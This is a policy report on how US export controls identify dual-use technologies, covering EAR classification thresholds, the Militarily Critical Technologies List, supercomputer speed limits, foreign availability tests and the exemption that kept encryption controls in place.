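# Identifying Emerging Technologies for Export Control: The Record and What It Implies for AI

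## How export control lists work

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send certain items abroad. States use export controls mostly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from rivals and armed groups. Dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, are much harder to define than finished weapons, because the same pump, chemical or computer chip can be used in a hospital or a missile program. Governments regulate these items mainly through control lists, which describe each one in technical terms. In 2018 the US Congress ordered the government to also identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies", many of which had no agreed description.

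In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls commercial and dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department handles arms under separate rules. A computer-controlled milling machine built in Ohio illustrates how the system works. The machine cuts curved metal parts by moving along and around five axes at once. Each of its straight axes is less than a metre long, and along one of them it returns to the same position to within 0.8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

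### One machine tool, from factory to license

The exporter first checks whether the regulations cover the item. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, apart from items that another agency controls exclusively and some published material. The Ohio machine is therefore "subject to the EAR", and it remains so if a workshop in Turkey resells it ten years later. A machine built abroad is generally also subject to the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of its value (10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations), or if it is the direct product of certain US technology. If the EAR apply, the exporter still has to check whether the export needs a license.

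The next step is to check the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of specifically described items. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the milling machine belongs in 2B001. The 2 stands for materials processing. The letter gives the product group, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains: A for equipment and components, B for test, inspection and production equipment, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology. According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, 2B001 covers a five-axis milling machine if its "unidirectional positioning repeatability", which measures how closely an axis returns to the same point when it approaches from the same side, is 0.9 micrometres or less on an axis shorter than a metre. The limit rises to 1.4 micrometres for axes from one metre up to four, and to 6.0 beyond that. The Ohio machine, at 0.8, is covered. A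 sister model at 1.0 would be outside 2B001, although a neighbouring entry might still cover it. An item that no entry describes belongs to the residual class EAR99, and most EAR99 items need no license.

The list sets a limit in micrometres, rather than simply covering "precision machine tools useful for making weapons", because exporters have to classify their own products, usually without talking to the government, and face penalties for getting it wrong. Two honest companies with the same machine should reach the same answer, and so should a customs officer in another country with a similar list. A number measured by a standard method makes that possible. Under the entry for machine tools, a builder may pick five machines of one model, measure each axis by an international standard (ISO 230-2:2014), and use the average result for the whole model. Axes longer than two metres are tested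 in two-metre segments. If a model misses the limit by 0.7 micrometres or less, the builder should have to reaffirm its accuracy every eighteen months, since a small improvement would make the model subject to control.

Whether the machine needs a license depends on where it is going. Every entry on the list has one or more "reasons for control", which for the Ohio machine are national security, nuclear nonproliferation and anti-terrorism. The exporter looks these up in the Commerce Country Chart, a table with a row for each country and columns for the reasons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chart and the list together determine whether an export to any given country needs a license. China has a mark in the national security column that applies to this machine, and Germany does not. Even where the chart has a mark, the exporter may be able to use a license exception,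 which the Bureau's *License Exceptions* defines as an authorization to ship under stated conditions without a license. The exception for low-value shipments is not available for 2B001.

If the buyer is in China and the exporter applies for a license, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days to approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, return it, or refer it to other departments. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives the Departments of Defense, Energy and State the authority to review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't answer in time counts as having no objection. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that still objects can appeal to a committee of senior officials, then to a board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce,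 and finally to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, but the count pauses for some steps, including checks on the buyer and requests for assurances from the buyer's government. The list therefore identifies sales for officials to review one by one, rather than settling who gets the machine.

### Goods, software and know-how

The machine is a good, which the EAR calls a commodity. The list also has entries for the software that runs it and for the "technology" behind it, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use it, such as drawings, tolerances and assembly procedures. Most of these entries have no measurable threshold of their own. They refer back to the hardware entry, so know-how is controlled because it is for making a controlled machine. An error in the hardware entry therefore carries over to the technology entry.

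Know-how can be exported without shipping a machine, for example by emailing a drawing abroad. The EAR also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a "deemed export". A release can happen through conversation, documents, or an inspection that reveals the technology. An engineer whose country is subject to a license requirement may therefore be free to operate the milling machine, but showing that engineer how it is built may require a license. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, but sending object code abroad is still an export.

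Under the published exclusion, unclassified technology and software are not subject to the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The exclusion does not cover goods. Narrow exceptions keep some encryption software under control after publication, along with files posted online that a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun frame. Results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish are also not subject to the EAR, unless a company or university decides to keep them proprietary.

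### By item, by use, by name

The list-based controls described so far apply to particular items. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, describes two other kinds in his *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024). End-use controls restrict exports of unlisted items for specific uses, and end-user controls restrict exports to specific organizations. Both exist because some useful items always fall below a precision threshold.

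A basic, less precise milling machine might need no license for China based on its specifications. It needs one if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it in making nuclear explosives, because the nuclear end-use control covers what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls "all items subject to the EAR", including EAR99 items. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a license for a specified transaction or item, whatever the list says about it. Some end-use controls apply only to certain items, including some less precise machine tools. *List of ECCNs Subject to Part 744 Regulations*, a compliance document from Florida International University, includes computer-controlled machines with a positioning accuracy better than 9 micrometres. That is roughly ten times the limit in 2B001, though the two figures measure slightly different things.

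The Entity List controls exports by the recipient's name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list a person, company or institute when there is reason to believe that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Suppliers then need a license to send it some or all items subject to the EAR. In *Unfinished Business* (2021), Emma Rafaelof, an analyst at the congressional commission before which Wolf testified, argues that naming recipients is useful against particular bad actors, while controls on a technology or an end use deal better with a broad risk. Exporters can easily look up a name, but a buyer can avoid the control by using a new one. End-use controls target what the government cares about most, but a buyer's use is the hardest thing for a seller to check.

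### What a listing sets off

Most of the Commerce Control List comes from multilateral regimes, groups of states that agree on common lists. Each member then writes the agreed entries into its own law. The largest list of dual-use goods belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose roughly forty members include the United States, Japan, Germany and Russia, but not China. One routine update, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021), revised 22 ECCNs to match what the members had decided more than a year before. Wassenaar published its current lists after a meeting in December 2025 (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Control Lists*), and each state sets its own date for bringing them into force.

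Moving a control from the US list to the multilateral regimes takes longer. The United States can list an item unilaterally and then ask the regimes to adopt the control. For a newly listed emerging or foundational technology, the 2018 law requires the State Department, together with Commerce, to propose the control to the regimes in the following year, Rafaelof explains. BIS can also put an unlisted item in a temporary class, renewable each year, while the government seeks agreement abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so every member must accept the proposal, which Wolf points out gives Russia a veto.

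Listing a technology also affects foreign investment, even if the technology is never exported. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks. Many filings with it are voluntary. A filing becomes mandatory when a foreign investor buys control of a US business that makes or designs a "critical technology", or gets certain rights in it such as a board seat, and the business would need a license to export that technology to the investor. The parties must file at least 30 days before they close the deal. eCFR's *Critical technologies* defines the term to include list entries from the multilateral regimes, a few other groups of entries, and any emerging or foundational technology controlled under the 2018 law. The definition does not include EAR99 items.

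In one example from eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, a company based in country F buys a US manufacturer whose product needs no license for F. The parties must still file a declaration, because a citizen of country G owns 25 percent of the buyer's voting shares and the product needs a license for G. Most license exceptions do not remove this duty. A small change in a technical threshold can therefore change which start-ups must file with the US government before they accept foreign investment, and a technology missing from the control list usually does not trigger this requirement.

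### Four questions for a workable control

Members of Wassenaar have written down what they look for before they list a dual-use item. It should be a major or key element of some military capability, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018) adds further criteria, among them availability outside the member states, the ability to control exports of the item effectively, and the ability to specify it clearly and objectively. Samuel Evans, in the Oxford thesis *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2009), finds three assumptions beneath international technology controls: that governments can know whom to aim them at, can control the transfer, and can define the item. Evans treats these as one way of framing dual-use technology, long in contention with another that sees mainly something to sell. Put as tests that a proposed control can pass or fail, the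 practical concerns come to four:

1. Can an exporter tell whether it has the item?
2. Does the description separate the dangerous uses from the ordinary ones?
3. Do the governments imposing the control hold the supply?
4. Can a transfer be seen and stopped?

A milling machine is easy to classify. Its maker has a specification sheet, a standard test and a number to compare with the threshold on the control list, and can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an official classification, which the agency is supposed to give within 14 days.

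Numerical thresholds are worse at separating military from civilian uses. A machine that holds 0.8 micrometres can shape parts for a missile or moulds for a camera lens. Drafters partly address this with exclusions. 2B001 excludes machines limited to making gears, crankshafts, faceted jewelry parts or dental prostheses, and lathes specially designed for contact lenses. Exclusions appear throughout the list. In 2021 BIS widened those in the shotgun entry because farmers use shotguns for the humane slaughter of cattle, sheep and horses. The items that remain controlled still include some meant for civilian use. Licensing officers can sort these by hand if there are few enough, but not if an entry covers half of an industry.

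The third question is about other countries. Several of the leading makers of precision machine tools are in Japan and Germany, so a US control that those countries did not match would mostly shift orders to them. Wolf argues that a unilateral control also gives American companies and their foreign competitors a reason to develop the technology outside the United States with no US content. The control then becomes ineffective and harms US industry, he says, at a speed that depends on the technology. He still accepts that some unilateral controls are warranted. Concern about unilateral controls is long-standing, and US law has a procedure for it, the foreign availability test, which determines whether buyers can get a comparable item from non-US sources in quantities that make the control ineffective.

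Transfers of equipment are easier to detect than transfers of know-how. A five-axis milling machine weighs several tonnes and needs a crate, a carrier, customs papers and usually a technician to install it, any of which gives an inspector a chance to notice. The drawings for the same machine can be emailed. On paper, the EAR are stricter about the drawings, which can need authorization even for a country such as Germany, where the machine itself needs no license. The rules even treat handing over a password as a transfer when the sender knows that it will release controlled technology, but a password doesn't pass through a port where an officer could inspect it. Control of know-how therefore rests largely on the exporter's own compliance, and it ends permanently once someone lawfully publishes the material.

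## 1976 to 2006: The critical technologies list and the speed limits on computers

In 1976 a panel of industrialists and officials told the US Defense Department that it most needed to control know-how, which is what inspectors find hardest to see. J. Fred Bucy, a senior executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the panel for the Defense Science Board, which advises the department. The panel's report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy report. Over the next thirty years the government tried two ways of deciding in advance which technologies matter. One grew out of the Bucy report and produced a very long list. The other covered only fast computers and set a speed threshold for controlling them.

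### The case for controlling know-how

A country that learns to design and build jet engines, rather than just buying one, can make the next model by itself, and nobody can take that ability back. The panel thought that taking a finished product apart rarely taught anyone how to make it. Its four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, ranked 17 ways in which technology passes between companies. They put turnkey factories, which a seller hands over ready to run, and licenses that come with extensive teaching at the top. Trade exhibits came last, and plain product sales did little better. The four rankings were very similar, though the panel admitted that any ordering was arbitrary.

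The panel concluded from this that three kinds of export deserved strict control: whole bodies of design and manufacturing information, with instructions; "keystone" equipment, the one special machine that completes an otherwise general-purpose production line; and products that came with sophisticated operating or maintenance know-how. How strict the controls should be depended on the kind of lead the United States held. If the buyer's country was moving along the same path, it would catch up anyway, and controls could only buy time. If American firms had made a conceptual leap, the panel wanted its key elements withheld from everyone except certain allies.

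In return, the panel wanted the government to control far fewer finished goods. The Commerce Department received more than 200 license applications a day, only 20 to 25 of them for communist countries, and officials gave product sales as much attention as factory deals. The panel found the department's list of controlled commodities "still too long". It wanted the allies to cut theirs too, in CoCom, the Cold War committee through which most NATO members and Japan coordinated their embargoes. The panel conceded that some harmful sales would go through, but said officials would have time for the dangerous ones.

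Bucy's colleagues also put little trust in buyers' promises about end use. A buyer can move a computer from factory accounts to weapons design, and the person checking is often the seller's own representative, who does not want to report a customer.

The panel did not complete the hardest part of its charter, which was to identify every technology area that needed the fullest protection. It studied four industries instead, and recommended that the Defense Department list the principal technologies as quickly as possible. Its findings suggested that such a list would be difficult to write. If the essence of a technology is the "detail of how to do things", an exporter has no specifications to compare with a threshold. The government also could not easily monitor the most important transfers. The panel worried about Americans hired as consultants in communist countries and about foreign students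 in US laboratories, and noted that the people involved might not know the law applied to them.

### A list that licensing officers did not use

Congress took up the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which ordered the Defense Department to identify technologies that would permit a significant advance in another country's military systems. The act's drafters copied the panel's three kinds of export almost word for word and added a fourth, keystone equipment that would give insight into an American military system. The resulting Militarily Critical Technologies List was first published in 1980. It had no legal force of its own, and Commerce was supposed to work its contents into the control list that exporters use.

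The list had 20 sections and more than 500 datasheets by the time the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published *Protecting Defense Technologies* in 2013. Each datasheet described a technology and gave the values at which experts judged it militarily critical. The sections ranged from two datasheets, on biomedical technology, to nearly eighty, on lasers, optics and sensors.

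Those values were often old. GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) reported that nine of the 20 sections, including electronics and information systems, had not been updated since 1996, although the program aimed to update every section within four years. The list still described some microprocessors as critical even though Commerce had already stopped controlling them.

How the Pentagon updated the list helps explain this. Volunteer experts from government, industry and universities wrote the sections, and they had no common understanding of "militarily critical". One working-group chair defined the term, while others left it to each member's judgment. Defense offices then had to validate the drafts. Of the 19 that GAO interviewed, eight said they lacked the expertise and five never commented. The program counted an office as agreeing if it did not respond within thirty days. Program officials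 told GAO that the process was working well because reviewers seldom commented.

Hardly anyone used the list for export control. The Air Force told its staff in 1996 not to rely on it, except as a sort of dictionary. Commerce did not consult it when deciding what to control. Neither did the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that reviews license applications, although Pentagon rules later directed it to. That office had 50 engineers and an informal network of specialists, and it trusted them to know more than a printed reference could contain.

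The Defense Department tried to repair the list. It doubled the budget to $4 million in fiscal year 2007, and its experts updated every section at least once in the following years. In 2011 the department cut the budget to about $1.5 million, disbanded the working groups and took the public version off the internet. Commerce and State Department officials told GAO that losing the updates had not impeded their work.

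The list also had problems unrelated to money. As early as 1982, two years after it appeared, Commerce, State and industry were complaining that it was too vague for daily licensing decisions. But officials who used it to protect weapons from tampering said that a fully useful version would have to be classified. Government reviewers could have used a classified list, but exporters could not have checked their products against it. The list therefore did not meet the most basic requirement of a workable control, that exporters can tell whether they have a controlled item.

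The list was still useful for less demanding purposes. The Defense Security Service, which tracks foreign attempts to steal military technology, liked its broad categories because they provided a standard way to sort the technologies being targeted. An official of the list program also fairly objected that relying on a network of engineers leaves no record and that two sets of experts may reach different answers.

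The Pentagon's companion list of technologies still under development is the closer precedent for the 2018 mandate, and it fared worse than the main list. In 2006, officials at the Office of Naval Research and the Naval Research Laboratory had never heard of it, and the Army's chief scientist's office called it overly broad. In 2013, its biological and biomedical sections still dated from 1999. GAO later marked all three of its 2013 recommendations on the main list as implemented but withheld the basis as classified or sensitive, so the public record doesn't show what replaced the list.

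### Computers by the number

With computers, the government started from a product it could measure. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed approval. Then millions of personal computers came onto the market from factories around the world, and in January 1985 Commerce dropped the requirement for the first group of them, including the IBM PC-XT. That left supercomputers, which a few American and Japanese companies built in small numbers. The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to regulate supercomputer exports jointly, according to *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments. At first the two governments used a list of the ten or so fastest machines. They never published the terms, and manufacturers came to think the decisions were arbitrary.

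In 1991 the two governments replaced the named machines with a speed limit. They measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops, a unit CoCom had adopted the year before. To rate a machine, an engineer took the speed of each computing element and adjusted it for word length, the number of bits handled at once. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit one for two thirds. The engineer then combined the elements into one figure, the "composite theoretical performance", with some allowance for how fast data could move between them. This figure was the hardware's theoretical top speed, whatever program it ran, so an exporter could work it out from the design without running the machine or asking the government.

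The table gives the main thresholds. The first three rows are the speeds at which a machine counted as a supercomputer and was subject to special security conditions, such as round-the-clock surveillance or limits on who could use it. From 1996, the figures are the speeds above which a sale to any of about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, needed a license.

| Date | Threshold |
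|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 megaflops (million floating-point operations per second) |
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops |
| January 1996 | 2,000 Mtops for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
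| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about eleven years but still kept falling behind new computers. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics early in 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company was now building workstations that exceeded it. His administration wanted to raise it to 2,000 Mtops but settled for 1,500 after talks with Japan.

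### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues wanted to choose the threshold by a method that others could repeat and dispute. They began from the premises that some important military problems require very fast computers, that some hostile or worrying countries can use the results, and that the machines have features that let governments control them. They argued that no threshold makes sense if any of these premises is false.

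The third premise sets a minimum for the threshold, called the lower bound of controllability. This is the speed of the fastest machine that governments cannot control, and a threshold below it will only burden sellers. Some machines are easier to control than others. The classic supercomputer was large, needed special power or cooling, and came directly from its maker, whose engineers installed it. A powerful workstation was harder to control because it was small and sold by the thousand, often through dealers who did not report back. Its owner could also buy it with a few processors and add more later, so a machine sold below the limit might exceed it a year later. The authors assumed that such a model stayed controllable for its first two years on the market. They also estimated the speed of the machines that Russia, China and India could build for themselves, and set the lower bound at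 whichever figure was higher.

Military uses set the upper limit for the threshold. People who designed aircraft, processed radar images or forecast battlefield weather were asked for the smallest machine on which they could do the job. A threshold above that requirement would let a rival buy enough computing power to do the same work. Ideally, the threshold should be above the speed of the fastest machine that can't be controlled and below the speed needed for the first important group of military uses that such a machine can't handle.

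In 1996, the fastest uncontrollable machine would reach about 4,800 Mtops. The first cluster of important uses above that level began at roughly 7,000 Mtops and included developing acoustic sensors, processing radar images and searching for incoming threats with a ship's infrared sensors. A government could therefore justify a threshold anywhere from about 4,800 to 7,000 Mtops. A cautious government could choose the bottom of the range to control everything it could, while one that cared more about sales could choose the top without giving up control over many uses.

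For 1997 the floor would jump to 7,600, past the start of that cluster. The next group of uses, including military weather prediction and work on unmanned aircraft, lay between 10,000 and 15,000. A range would remain, but some of the uses that had marked its ceiling a year earlier would already fall below the floor.

In January 1996 the government set the limit for civilian buyers at 7,000 Mtops, exactly the top of the study's range for that year. The limit for military buyers was 2,000, well below the bottom of that range. By the study's reasoning, the military limit would have covered only machines that a determined army could get through a dealer.

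The study also plotted roughly 600 research, design and testing uses, most of which needed less than 1,000 Mtops, far below any enforceable threshold. The computing power needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode was already beyond control. A speed threshold therefore restricted only a small group of demanding uses, and commercial buyers were moving into the same range of machines.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the study on both bounds. The auditors thought the study lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, and noted that it did not assess how countries of concern could use them. The second objection seems stronger, because the ceiling came from American engineers describing American practice, and the authors acknowledged that scientists with poor hardware might write better programs and need less computing power. But collecting the missing information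 was the government's job, and the auditors found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not worked out the speeds at which particular countries could put computers to military use.

Goodman and Wolcott returned to the problem with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for high-performance computers, but few that were at once extremely important, within reach of a country of concern, and dependent on machines that governments could still control. When they asked the national security agencies which countries could use such computers effectively, they got few answers.

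### Clusters of ordinary machines

The 1995 study had described how its range might disappear. If the industry moved from building powerful single machines to selling ordinary parts that buyers could combine, the fastest controllable computer and the fastest uncontrollable one would become closer in speed. Something similar had already happened in India. Its weather bureau received an American Cray supercomputer in 1986 under conditions that kept the country's scientists away from it. Unhappy with such terms and with foreign prices, Indian institutes built their own machines from commercially available processors. The United States and Japan controlled finished supercomputers but not the supply of processors. By the mid-1990s the institutes had installed more than thirty of their best-known type of machine, including some in Germany, Britain and Russia.

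A cluster is a group of separate computers that are linked over a network and divide a problem among them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) cites reports by a Commerce advisory committee and the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory that clusters made from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 Mtops. The new limit for China and Russia was 28,000. One computing facility in India advertised clusters of workstations while it was on the Entity List.

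By the time the government set the limit at 28,000 Mtops, little remained of the method. Officials expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 Mtops to be widely available early in 2001, so they set the limit slightly above that. This floor counted only single machines, not clusters. The government had almost no basis for a ceiling. The 1998 study had identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 Mtops. The President's report to Congress covered 22 of them and did not address what it would mean for US security if Russia or China could run any of them. With clusters counted, the floor was 70,000 Mtops, well above the level of all 172, so no threshold could be both enforceable and low enough to restrict those applications.

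The 70,000 figure should be treated with some caution. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that a cluster is easier to build than to run, because without the supplier's software people must schedule the jobs and move the data by hand. Problems whose parts need constant communication also run poorly across a slow network. Mtops ratings reflected little of this. Government and industry experts had found in 1997 that the delivered performance of machines could differ by a factor of two from what the formula implied, and GAO reported broad agreement that the unit was out of date. GAO, which had doubted in 1998 that the machines were uncontrollable, now called the whole control system for high performance computers ineffective and asked Commerce to convene experts on alternatives. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already studying the matter, but neither supplied evidence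 of this when GAO asked for it.

The thresholds of 2001 and 2002 followed, and in April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced Mtops with adjusted peak performance, which counts only floating-point calculations on words of 64 bits or more, the kind that scientific simulation needs. The measure multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight, 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A computer with ordinary processors reached it at a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second (0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75), and a vector machine at about a third of that speed.

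The weights made the rule strictest for the specialized machines that few companies made, and the drafters excluded computers joined only by an ordinary network. A laboratory abroad could still buy machines that each fell below the limit, and so needed no license on account of their speed, and connect as many as it could afford. Customs officers would see only a shipment of ordinary computers.

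## 1979 to 2000: Foreign availability tests and encryption

A control still costs American companies sales when buyers can get around it, as they did by linking ordinary computers into clusters. Until the early 1970s, the government could control an export even if other countries sold the same item. According to GAO, Congress gave companies a remedy in 1977 by directing the President not to control items that buyers could get elsewhere unless national security required it. The Export Administration Act of 1979 kept this rule. Under its text in the U.S. Code (2012), the President also had to give strong emphasis to negotiations to end the foreign supply.

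### What a claimant has to prove

Part 768 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, sets out the procedure. A claim of foreign availability must meet all four criteria.

- **Non-US source.** The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **Available in fact.** The country in question makes the item or can get it from a third country.
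- **Comparable quality.** The foreign item has the characteristics in the control list entry and resembles the US item in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life.
- **Sufficient quantity.** Foreign suppliers can provide enough to make the US control ineffective.

Each criterion is narrower than it looks. A foreign machine full of American parts may be subject to the EAR, so claimants are supposed to show where the components come from. A machine that Japan or Germany exports only under license ordinarily does not count as available, because both countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* recommends the procedure to exporters whose competitors are in countries outside Wassenaar.

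Sufficient quantity is the hardest criterion to prove. For a "controlled country", a group that includes China and Russia, a quantity is sufficient if it meets the country's military needs. An American toolmaker can hardly know how many tools the Chinese armed forces need. BIS therefore accepts indirect evidence, such as mass production abroad, spare factory capacity, or signs that the country is not trying to buy the item in the West. It also asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for estimates.

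Any company or trade association can file a foreign availability claim at any time. A company denied a license has 90 days to argue that the buyer could get the item elsewhere. The technical advisory committees, which advise Commerce on particular groups of items, can certify foreign availability to controlled countries, and Commerce can open an assessment itself. Claimants need only "reasonable evidence", meaning relevant and credible information such as catalogs, photographs, sales receipts or eyewitness accounts of a machine in operation. Once BIS accepts a claim, it must gather further evidence and recommend a finding. The Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide on a company's claim and 90 days to decide on an advisory committee's certification.

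Plasma etching tools, which cut fine patterns into silicon wafers, went through the whole procedure. In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association of chip-equipment suppliers, claimed that China was making tools as good as the controlled American kind. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2015), BIS opened an assessment that September and sent officials to China to visit a manufacturer and a chip factory that used a Chinese tool. In February 2015 the Under Secretary found that the equipment met all four criteria.

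### What the government can do after a positive finding

When BIS finds foreign availability, it is normally supposed to decontrol the item or approve the license it refused. The approval covers only the quantity in that application, while decontrol must extend to similar, less advanced items. For controlled countries, though, the United States first takes the proposed change to its partners, because most national security controls come from a multilateral list.

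The President can also keep the control despite the finding by declaring that removing it would harm national security. This override lasts six months. While it is in force, the government must negotiate with the supplier countries to cut off the foreign supply, and the President can extend it by up to twelve months if the talks are progressing. If the talks fail, BIS must drop the license requirement. A claimant can appeal a negative finding within the agency but cannot appeal an override. The 1979 Act also exempted most licensing and control decisions from judicial review, as the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains.

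The 18-month limit constrains the President, but Part 768 applies only to national security controls. If the government also has a foreign policy reason to restrict an item, a finding of foreign availability does not oblige it to decontrol the item.

SEMI got a partial remedy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the State Department to propose that the Wassenaar Arrangement drop the control. Later in 2015, BIS made the etching equipment eligible for a license exception for civilian buyers, but it abolished that exception for all items in 2020.

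### Nine decisions in four years

Commerce set up a foreign availability program in 1983. By July 1987 it had begun 35 assessments and finished nine.

| Result | Products |
|---|---|
| Decontrolled | Automatic wafer saws; uncooled infrared laser detectors |
| No license needed under the existing rules | Floppy disks; two kinds of laboratory spectrometer |
| No foreign availability | Mask aligners for chipmaking; Winchester disk drives; aerial film; digital office switching systems |

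The nine completed cases took an average of 16 months, against a standard of 90 days, and one unfinished case had been open for almost four years. GAO's *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987) reported that amendments Congress passed in 1985 to shrink the control list had not done so.

Part of the delay came from the difficulty of getting evidence, since foreign manufacturers have little reason to share their production data with the US government. The Pentagon caused the rest. Commerce officials told GAO that Defense often disputed positive findings and had never opposed a negative one. The law required Commerce only to consult Defense, but GAO found Commerce reluctant to publish over Defense's objections. Commerce denied this. The two departments also could not agree on how to share evidence. Commerce would let Defense read its evidence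 at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff to do so and wanted copies. Neither fully shared what it had.

Even the program's first success was slow. Commerce published its finding on wafer saws in July 1986 and freed sales to non-communist countries within a week. Sales to the Soviet bloc waited until March 1987 for approval from CoCom, the allied export control committee. Clearing the cables that instructed the American delegation took two of those months because Commerce and Defense disagreed.

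Industry submitted only ten of the 35 cases, and company officials said they would not use the program unless it led to decontrol. Results improved late in 1987, when Commerce decontrolled certain ship propellers and published positive findings on three more products. President Reagan also declined to override the findings on wire bonders, jig grinders and 16-bit microcomputers. When Commerce took these steps in late 1987, Congress was considering a bill that would lift the license requirement whenever Commerce missed its deadline.

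The program was barely active two decades later. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported starting one assessment in 2008, and its guidance for claimants describes only the etching case. Officials also consider foreign supply outside these assessments, when they revise the control list, and by mid-1987 Commerce had started 38 in-house reviews for that purpose. But an exporter with evidence of foreign supply had no assurance of a prompt answer.

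### The 2018 version

The 1979 Act lapsed in 1994, and successive presidents kept its regulations in force under emergency powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed most of the 1979 Act (U.S. Code, 2019) and replaced its foreign availability provisions with one clause. That clause requires Commerce to set up a process for judging whether a foreign item is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantities to make a US control ineffective (printed with the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*). The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity".

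Congress did not specify the mechanism, which could be decontrol, negotiation, or pressure on the foreign supplier. The clause sets no deadline, gives companies no right to file a claim, and does not limit how long a control can stay in place after a positive finding.

The new Act does warn, in the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, and says the government should limit them to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. An official who wants a unilateral control can usually name such an interest, so the warning has little force without a procedure for applying it. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, thinks the Act's economic considerations carry more weight, and argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective by the Act's criteria for emerging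 technologies.

BIS had not rewritten Part 768 by June 2026. The text still relies on the 1979 Act and provides for sending proposals to the "former COCOM regime". Its list of controlled countries includes Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, which are now NATO allies.

### Encryption escapes the test

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

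In the early 1990s the State Department licensed strong encryption as a munition. From 1992 companies could easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. By 1995 a student in France had broken such a key in about eight days using idle computers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government considered controls on strong encryption necessary for national security, foreign policy and law enforcement, while industry objected that the controls stopped manufacturers from marketing products available abroad.

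In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), controlled it for both national security and foreign policy reasons. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would let the authorities obtain a spare key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

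The move to Commerce would have let software companies file foreign availability claims, but the same order, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), suspended the foreign availability provisions for encryption products. Clinton determined that encryption exports could harm the United States even where comparable foreign products "are or appear to be available", and that officials could not discuss the facts in public or in court without revealing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign supply but did not have to act on it.

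An ordinary override would have suited the government much less, because it would have required talks with every supplier country, and the control would have ended within 18 months if the talks failed. The exemption had no end date and is still in Part 768.

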